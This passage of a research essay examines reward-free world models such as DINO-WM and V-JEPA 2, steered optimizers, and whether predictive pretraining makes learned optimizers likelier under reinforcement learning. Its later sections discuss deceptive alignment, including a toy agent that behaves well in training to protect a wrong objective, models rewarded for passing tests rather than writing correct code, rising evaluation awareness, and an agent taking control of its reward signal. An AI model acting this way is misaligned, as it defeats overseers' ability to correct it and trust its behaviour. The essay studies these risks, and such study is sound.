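LeCun also co-authored two working systems that plan with a reward-free world model. Both replace the intrinsic cost and the critic with a simple distance to a goal image.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained by other researchers, with its weights frozen. It trains a network to predict the encoder's features for the next image from recent features and actions. The training data are existing recordings without rewards. To reach a goal, the planner minimises ‖ẑ(T) − z(g)‖², the squared distance between the features predicted after T steps and those of the goal image. It searches by the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best, draws new samples near them and repeats. Following gradients through the model, as LeCun had proposed, worked less well here.

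The tasks include navigating mazes, pushing an object across a table and gathering loose particles into a square. On the hardest tasks, Zhou and colleagues report an average improvement of 45% over earlier world models. The same model could handle new maze layouts and object shapes within a family of tasks.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and predicting the features of the hidden parts. They then froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. The predictor received the arm's position and movements, but no rewards and no information about the operator's goal or whether the operator achieved it.

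Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour and also takes a goal image. The table gives success rates as percentages, with ten trials per laboratory for each task that involves an object.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
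| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Move while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Move while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10 | 65 |

The V-JEPA 2 paper also reports results from planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action and never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds per action.

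The result is impressive for a world model trained without reward, but the researchers supplied more than the objective. For the pick-and-place tasks, they provided three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in its final place. The robot worked towards each for a fixed number of steps. Without the first two photographs, it would have had to plan much further ahead, and the model's prediction errors build up over long rollouts. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Because Octo learns by imitation, we can't tell from the comparison how the robot would have done with a model trained on reward.

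The survey *World Models* describes JEPA models as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant", but the loss selects only for predictability. Relevance to the task comes from a person's choice of training videos or, later, of the goal image.

In some work from 2026, the world model and the objective are no longer learned from separate signals. JEPA-Bisim, for example, brings reward back into a model of this kind. Zhu describes "world-action models", which predict both what happens next and what to do next. Both predictions follow from a single joint distribution over actions and observations, so one network can learn both. If the network learns its actions from demonstrations, its objective and its world model both come from prediction.

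### Steered optimizers

*Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) describes a brain-like agent that falls between a planner with a replaceable cost function and a network trained on reward. In Byrnes's account, the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, learns a world model and uses it to pursue goals, while the subcortex beneath it sends reward signals that shape those goals.

Byrnes calls such an agent a steered optimizer and contrasts it with a mesa-optimizer, whose internal search procedure emerges from training. Engineers build the search procedure of a steered optimizer, and a steering signal shapes the optimizer's objective while it runs. For humans, the outer process is evolution in the mesa-optimizer picture and the subcortex in the steered-optimizer picture.

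*Risks from Learned Optimization* asks when a trained network will be an optimizer and what its objective will then be. Engineers build a steered optimizer to be an optimizer, but its objective remains open because the steering signal doesn't write goals directly into the agent. For example, a child who enjoys sugar may come to want a trip to a particular bakery, although nothing in the subcortex represents bakeries. That desire is made up of concepts from the child's world model, and it can persist after the bakery changes its recipe.

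Steering can correct an agent during its lifetime, which evolution can't do. But an agent that understands the steering signal might try to control it. The discussion of Byrnes's post suggests that hedonism is the nearest human equivalent to an agent whose goal is whatever its subcortex rewards. Such an agent would follow every change in the signal, but it would also have a reason to take control of it.

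LeCun's agent is a steered optimizer in this sense. Engineers write its planner, the intrinsic cost provides the steering signal, and the critic learns from that signal what to value.

### An argument for safety and its weak points

Separate origins suggest a reason to think that such agents could be safer than networks trained end to end on reward:

1. Observations correct the world model's errors, whatever the agent's goal is.
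2. The world model therefore carries no goal.
3. The objective must then be in some other part of the agent, which people can inspect or replace.

This argument is partly right, though each of its steps has a weakness. If the lever agent wrongly predicts that the left lever lowers the shutter, the next image, which shows the lit lamp, corrects the prediction whether its goal is to light the lamp or lower the shutter. No observation corrects a wrong goal in the same way. The robots also show that the objective can be replaced separately, at least for short tasks.

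**Observations can correct the world model only about situations the agent encounters.** The policy still selects the training data, as it did in most of the experiments with blocked gradients. Zhou and colleagues give this as a reason to train on recordings instead. An agent with no reason to visit the late rooms may keep its errors about them indefinitely.

Planning makes the remaining errors more serious because the search selects the action sequence with the best predicted outcome. If the model wrongly predicts a good outcome for an unusual action, the search will tend to find that action. Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the arm to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were unlike those in the model's training data. This avoided one known source of error, but in a more complex task researchers may not know where the errors are.

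**A model that predicts people has to model their goals.** Assran and colleagues tested whether V-JEPA 2 could anticipate what a cook would do one second later. A small network trained on its frozen features included the right action in its five guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. Much of the accuracy at one second may come from the movement of the cook's hands. Accuracy falls over longer periods, when prediction would depend more on what the cook is trying to make.

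An agent can represent a cook's goal without having that goal itself. In V-JEPA 2-AC, the model's predictions about people are never used to choose the robot's actions, so "carries no goal" is still a fair description of the model's role. The distinction between representing a goal and having one is much less secure in a network that outputs actions as well as predictions, because a network that imitates a cook who is trying to make soup will itself behave as if it were trying to make soup. The next section discusses the separate question of whether later training on reward could also turn such knowledge into an optimizer with its own objective.

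**A learned value function can contain the wrong objective even if the programmed cost is right.** Suppose the lever agent can plan five rooms ahead. In room 7, no sequence it simulates reaches the reward in room 20, so its choice of lever depends entirely on the critic. If the left lever is correct and also lights the lamp, the lamp is lit in every successful episode, and the critic may learn to value it. Now suppose someone rewires the room so that the right lever lights the lamp, while the left lever still leads to the reward. A few observations correct the world model, but if the critic still values the lamp, the planner will use the accurate prediction to choose the right lever and miss the reward.

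Reading the intrinsic cost wouldn't reveal this error, because that cost is still 1 minus the reward. Further failures would eventually correct the critic, but with a sparse reward, every other error produces the same zero. Without the critic, the agent would have no reason to prefer either lever until room 16. DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC avoid the problem only because people give them goals that a short plan can reach.

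**Someone has to state the objective in terms of concepts that the model has learned.** This applies even to a goal image, because the planner measures distance between features rather than between the objects a person has in mind. V-JEPA 2 represents each frame by 16 × 16 patches with 1,408 numbers each, or 360,448 in total. Suppose the goal image shows a cup on a shelf, with the cup covering 4 patches and the robot's arm covering 30. If a mismatch adds about the same amount to the distance in every patch, putting the arm in the right pose reduces the distance over seven times as much as moving the cup, even though the person meant the cup.

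An image is also a poor way to express many goals. Many different images would satisfy "Put the cup on any shelf, but don't disturb the papers." Assran and colleagues suggest connecting such models to language models so that users can state goals in words. The system would still have to connect the words to features that match what the user means, including in situations that neither the user nor the training data covered.

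The same difficulty affects LeCun's intrinsic cost. A sensor can measure heat or battery charge directly, so engineers can hard-wire those drives. He also proposes that the agent should feel good when it perceives joy in people nearby. No sensor measures joy, so this part of the cost must be computed from *s*, the output of a learned perception module. If the module keeps learning, the values of *s* that once indicated joy may come to indicate something else, and the fixed cost would then reward the wrong thing. Freezing the module would prevent this but would also stop the agent's perception from improving.

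Even with a frozen module, engineers would have to identify joy from examples, and the planner would search for any predicted state that scores well. People with fixed smiles might score as well as happy people. Penalizing human pain has a similar flaw, since unconscious people show no pain.

Zhu assumes in his formulation that the reward is given, and notes that designing it is a substantial engineering problem. Better prediction can help, because a model that distinguishes real joy from a fixed smile gives engineers a more accurate concept to refer to. But they still have to find that concept among hundreds of thousands of numbers and check that they have identified it correctly.

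## Whether a pretrained world model makes a learned optimizer more likely under later reinforcement learning

In V-JEPA 2-AC, engineers wrote the search procedure and a person supplied the goal. Language-model agents usually have no separate planner, and reward training changes the same weights that hold their knowledge. Reward training could therefore turn the network itself into a mesa-optimizer that searches for ways to reach an objective of its own. A sparse reward provides few bits of information, but they may be enough for the network to learn search and an objective if predictive pretraining has already given it a world model.

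### Why training might produce search

Finding a policy that performs well in a difficult environment takes a lot of selection. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, one for each halving of the set of possible policies. Training can use this selection to tune heuristics, or to build a network that does some of the selecting itself by searching for a good action each time it acts. Hubinger and colleagues expect heuristics wherever engineers use far more computation to train a network than to run it. Search has the advantage when most situations are new, because it can look for the best action in the current situation, while a heuristic has to work in every situation that triggers it.

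They illustrate this with a toy model. An environment has N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training provides P bits of selection in total. It spends f(x) of them on a network that can do x bits of search in each version, and divides the rest among the versions. Each version then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Without search it would get P/N, so search pays when N is greater than f(x)/x, as long as P is at least f(x). The more varied the environment, the more search pays.

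A bias towards simple networks also makes a learned optimizer more likely. A procedure for finding a path through any maze has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze, so training that strongly favours short descriptions might produce the general procedure even from a single maze. A bias towards fast networks makes search less likely, because search takes time to run.

Gradient descent may also fail to find a network that searches, even if that network would earn a high reward. It improves each part of a network given what the other parts currently do, and a search procedure may not raise the reward until much of it is in place. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect parts that depend on few others to develop first.

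In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger divides such a network into a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective. He presents this as a convenient picture and doubts that real networks divide so neatly.

### The argument that prediction lowers the bar

These ideas suggest an argument about networks that train on prediction before they train on reward:

1. A network that searches needs a world model, a search procedure and an objective.
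2. Gradient descent adds a part more easily if the parts it depends on are already there.
3. Predictive training builds the world model before any reward arrives.
4. Reward then only has to produce the search procedure and the objective.
5. Both can be short, so a few bits of reward may be enough.
6. For the same amount of reward, a learned optimizer is therefore more likely with predictive pretraining than without it.

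Step 2 comes from the 2019 paper, and steps 1 and 3 come from Hubinger's talk, which describes pretraining as mostly world modelling. Both sources partly support step 5, since the maze procedure is short and an objective like "gold coins" is short once the network has the concept. Steps 4 and 6 are inferences from the other steps. No published work seems to make the whole argument or to compare these lengths with the amount of information in a sparse reward.

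To illustrate how large the effect could be with invented numbers, suppose a world model requires 1,000,000 bits, and a search procedure and objective together require 10,000. The network can pick the best of about a million plans, which is 20 bits of search. If reward has to supply everything, search is worthwhile only in an environment with more than 50,500 versions, at 20 bits per version. If prediction has already supplied the world model, more than 500 versions are enough. Reward also has to provide enough bits in total. In Schulman's maths experiment it provided at most 320,000, which is far more than the 10,000 needed with pretraining but less than a third of the 1,010,000 needed without it.

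A short description doesn't make the first reward come any sooner, though. In the lever task with pictures on the walls, an agent that can already predict what each lever does needs only a rule to choose the lever whose predicted result matches the picture. But it still has to pull levers at random until it first succeeds. The argument is therefore stronger for language models, because pretraining gives them the knowledge and makes them succeed fairly often from the start.

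### Can search use the pretrained model?

To search, a network has to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken, build further predictions on those, and compare the outcomes. A network may predict typical sequences of events well and still be bad at this. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter models to write plans. Data that covered many of the possible states, such as random walks, generally led to better world models on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Step 3 may also fail for a particular environment. For example, before further training, Lu and colleagues' model usually couldn't identify the consequences of household actions.

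A network may also contain a plan that it never uses, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looks for plans through both probes and interventions.

The closest test of whether pretraining makes search easier to learn is in *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026). Each model reads a list of connections that form a star, with several equal-length branches leading out from a centre, and has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. The branches look alike near the centre, so a model can beat guessing only by tracing connections between the target and the centre. Training used only the correct final answer, and the models couldn't write out their reasoning. Every training problem for a given model had the same depth.

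A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to solve problems three steps deep. Fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B got no deeper, while fine-tuned Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps. Pretraining helped more with breadth, since Qwen 2.5-7B could solve three-step problems with ten branches, which the small transformer couldn't. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune, reached seven steps with a few examples in the prompt.

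The models seem to have had more trouble discovering the procedure than running it. Models trained directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on shallower problems could solve some problems of those lengths. Earlier work also found that small transformers can learn much deeper search if their training mixes shallow and deep problems. We would expect these results if gradient descent can extend a working search procedure but can't easily find a complete one all at once.

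Pretraining made search somewhat easier to learn, but a model thousands of times larger gained only about two steps of search depth. The experiment also tests only part of the lower-bar argument. The prompt contained the whole graph, so the models didn't need a learned world model, and pretraining could have helped only through more general skills. They also learned from the correct answers, which carry more information than a success-or-failure reward.

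### Search or habit?

Pretraining also makes habits easier to learn. A model that has read many solutions to similar problems can often recognise which method to use, and reward may only have to make that choice more likely. In the toy model, each version of the environment needed its own policy. If each habit works for 100 problems, the 10,000 problems in Schulman's experiment count as only about 100 versions. That is below the threshold of 500, so search no longer has an advantage over habits, even though prediction has already supplied the world model. This seems to be the weakest point of the lower-bar argument, because pretraining makes a learned optimizer more likely only if it helps search more than it helps the alternatives.

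Experiments on rewarded agents give mixed evidence. The Sokoban networks developed plans from reward alone, on varied levels where mistakes are permanent. In the ECHO experiments, reward greatly improved the agents' success without improving their predictions. The agents may have learned better habits, or they may have learned to search with the knowledge they had.

Language models form some plans inside the network. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that plan have features that represent an upcoming word, such as "accountant", and cause the model to write "an" rather than "a" before it. This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise found that models plan only a short distance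 ahead inside the network while they write out their reasoning. A network can retrieve a plan without comparing alternatives, so a represented plan isn't by itself evidence of search.

A reasoning model can instead search in the text it writes. For example, it may write down three approaches, estimate where each leads and continue with the best. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the search, the models learned to solve problems 20 steps deep within 20 training updates. Reinforcement learning usually allows written reasoning, so it may produce this kind of search long before it produces much search inside a single pass through the network. If we count the written reasoning as part of the system, such a model could meet the definition of a learned optimizer, but people would be able to read much of the search. Xu and colleagues see this as a reason to be more confident in monitoring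 what models write.

### When engineers supply the planner

Engineers can build a planner around a network so that the network gains less from searching internally. Hubinger and colleagues expect this gain to shrink as the explicit search gets stronger. MuZero's policy network, for example, doesn't have to compare long sequences of moves because a programmed search already does so.

Search inside the network can still help beyond the point where the planner stops. If the lever agent's planner looks five rooms ahead, its value estimate has to cover the remaining rooms, and a network that searched through them could estimate their value better. Dreamer's actor might also benefit from inner search, since it acts in the environment without a planner.

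Programming the planner doesn't determine the agent's objective either. As with Byrnes's steered optimizers, engineers may build the search while training shapes the objective. They can train a separate network to predict the reward and have the planner use its predictions, which lets them correct bad predictions directly. But the training data don't fully determine what that network will predict in unfamiliar situations.

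### Could prediction supply the search and the objective?

Training on prediction alone may select for search. The small transformer in the star experiments learned to trace paths using only a next-token loss, because it couldn't predict the answer any other way. More broadly, Hubinger and colleagues raise the possibility that a network that predicts people well may need machinery for comparing options, because people often choose that way. The network could then reuse this machinery for its own choices.

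Pretrained models may also already have a way to represent an objective. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, examined how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model tracks a list of subtasks, such as checking for palindromes and then counting long words. They found 122 attention heads (parts of the network that copy information from earlier text) whose combined output represents the next subtask. When they copied this output into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same subtask in that language.

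The model seems to keep rereading the task description and comparing it with the code so far, rather than carrying the goal forward as it writes. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the description while the rest of the network read the original. In about 94% of cases, the model switched to the subtask in the substituted description. Changing the heads' record of progress had the predicted effect in about 57% of cases, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads.

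The prompt lists the steps and the model only has to work out which one is next, so this isn't evidence of search. But it suggests that reinforcement learning may not need to train an objective into the weights. A model that already takes its goal from the prompt could search for ways to achieve it, and reward would only have to strengthen that use of the goal. Learning an optimizer would then take even less in total than in the six-step argument, but the optimizer would come mainly from pretraining, and reward would mostly determine when the model uses it.

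### Knowledge of the training process before goals

The lower-bar argument is about whether a learned optimizer arises at all, but what the network already knows at that point may also affect the optimizer's objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a network has the wrong objective but behaves well in training in order to keep it. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid in five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two episodes, and will replace its objective if it goes to B. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, it gets there only once and pursues A from then on. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three.

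An agent has a reason to do this only if its objective extends beyond the next change to its weights. It must also know that training is selecting it for some objective, have some idea of which one, and expect that selection to end.

Predicting text can give an agent knowledge of training, because the text includes papers about machine learning. Learning to predict images of lamps and shutters might reduce the compute the lever agent needs for search, but it wouldn't give the agent any information about its own training.

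In his talk, Hubinger argues that a network will usually learn about a complex training objective before training has shaped its goals to match that objective precisely. A rough goal earns nearly as much reward as an exact one in most situations, so refining it soon brings little benefit, while most of the early improvement comes from learning about the world. The network's world model then contains more information about the training objective than its goals do. Gradient descent can use this information by replacing the goals with a pointer to the world model's concept of the training objective. It could also make the existing goals long-term, and the network would then infer that it should do whatever training rewards. Hubinger thinks extending the goals is easier, because a pointer has to pick out exactly the right thing. For example, a duckling that follows whatever it sees first may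 follow a person instead of its mother.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that networks with knowledge of their own situation could learn to behave deceptively to get reward while developing goals that their developers didn't intend.

Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* takes the opposing view. Wheaton assumes that developers will continue to pretrain models on prediction and then train them to follow directions within ethical limits. He argues that early understanding then helps, because a model that already understands the intended goal when it starts to acquire goals can learn that goal directly, before it has a wrong objective to protect.

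The two sides can agree that knowledge comes first but disagree about whether the model already has a wrong objective of its own when training connects that knowledge to its behaviour. Wheaton's position seems stronger for a model straight out of pretraining, which may not have a stable long-term objective. Hubinger himself said in 2022 that GPT-3 seemed to be only modelling the world. Wheaton's position seems weaker after long reinforcement learning on a reward that differs from what the developers want. A model rewarded for programming may represent "make the tests pass" as easily as "write correct code", and the reward favours passing the tests wherever the two conflict.

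A model whose objective is only to pass the current tests has no reason to deceive anyone for the sake of a later goal. Hubinger and colleagues say it isn't clear when training would favour an objective that extends across updates, although tasks whose effects last from one episode to the next might do so. Pretraining makes it easier for a model to learn about the training process, but doesn't obviously make such an objective more likely. Behaving well also protects an objective only if the updates that reward good behaviour don't change that objective, and nobody has shown that they wouldn't.

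### What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

If reward only has to make a small change to a pretrained network, one would expect reinforcement learning mostly to bring out abilities the network already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by the chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts, which is

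1 − (1 − p)^k

if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when *k* was large.

Suppose the original model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. With one attempt per problem it solves about one of them, and with 256 attempts it solves about 92. If reinforcement learning makes the model solve 50 of the problems every time and the others never, it solves 50 with either number of attempts, so it has become much more reliable on those 50 without being able to solve anything new.

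*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, argues that reinforcement learning can extend what a pretrained model can do. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and report that it solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) suggests that one way reinforcement learning can help is by generating new exploratory data. Testing the original model with many attempts can also overstate its ability, because some attempts reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning.

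It seems likely that short reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that longer training on varied tasks can add new ones. Neither result is much evidence about whether an agent has learned to search, because training could bring out an existing habit or search procedure, and either could let the agent solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

The size of the change in the weights doesn't settle the question either. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights. That doesn't imply a small adjustment, because 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is 400 million weights, far more than a simple search procedure would need. Some weights may also look unchanged only because very small updates are lost to rounding.

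In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported more direct evidence about knowledge of the training process. In one experimental run of reinforcement learning, the rate at which the model showed awareness that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reward training can therefore make a model bring up such knowledge more often, whether or not it teaches the model anything new. But a model that notices a test may not change its behaviour, and even if it does, it need not have a long-term objective. A single run also can't show how common the increase is.

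None of these studies tests for search inside the network. Some work from 2026 comes closer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, for example, used probes to decode a rough map and multi-step plans from the representations of a language-model agent in a grid world. After the agent had reasoned, its representations contained less about the layout and more about the next action. No study seems to have compared internal search in the same network before and after reward training.

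### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could train several copies of the same network on a large set of varied puzzles like Sokoban. One copy would start from random weights. Another would first learn to predict the consequences of actions, and a third would do the same with consequences paired with the wrong actions, as in Lu and colleagues' control. All would then get the same reward training. The copy without pretraining would probably succeed less often, so researchers would have to compare the copies both after equal amounts of reward and at equal rates of success. The pretraining data should come from random play, because recordings of skilled players could teach the network to imitate search.

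| Explanation | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction lowers the cost of search | The pretrained copy has a world model but no search | Search appears with less reward than in the other copies |
| Prediction already produces search | The pretrained copy searches | Reward mainly changes what the search aims for |
| Prediction makes habits cheaper | The pretrained copy has a world model but no search | The pretrained copy succeeds with less search than the untrained copy |
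| Pretraining only keeps the network trainable | No search in any copy | Pretraining on the wrong consequences helps just as much |

Researchers should probe for options that the agent considers and then rejects, along with their predicted results, because finding only the chosen plan can't distinguish search from habit. They would then intervene to test whether the agent uses those predictions. In the lever task with pictures on the walls, they could swap the features that represent the predicted effects of the two levers. An agent that compares predictions should switch levers, while one that has learned a direct link from picture to lever should not. They could also change the feature that represents the goal and check whether the agent finds good routes to the new goal in puzzles it has never seen.

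A separate experiment with language models is needed to test whether it matters if a model acquires knowledge before goals. One model would read accurate documents about its future training before it starts to learn from reward, and another would read them only afterwards. Both would train on a slightly wrong reward and then on a corrected one. Researchers would then test both in situations where the documents imply that training has ended. If early knowledge helps a model protect a wrong objective, the model that read the documents first should return to the old goal more often. If early knowledge instead helps training instill the intended goal, that model should adopt the corrected goal sooner and keep it.
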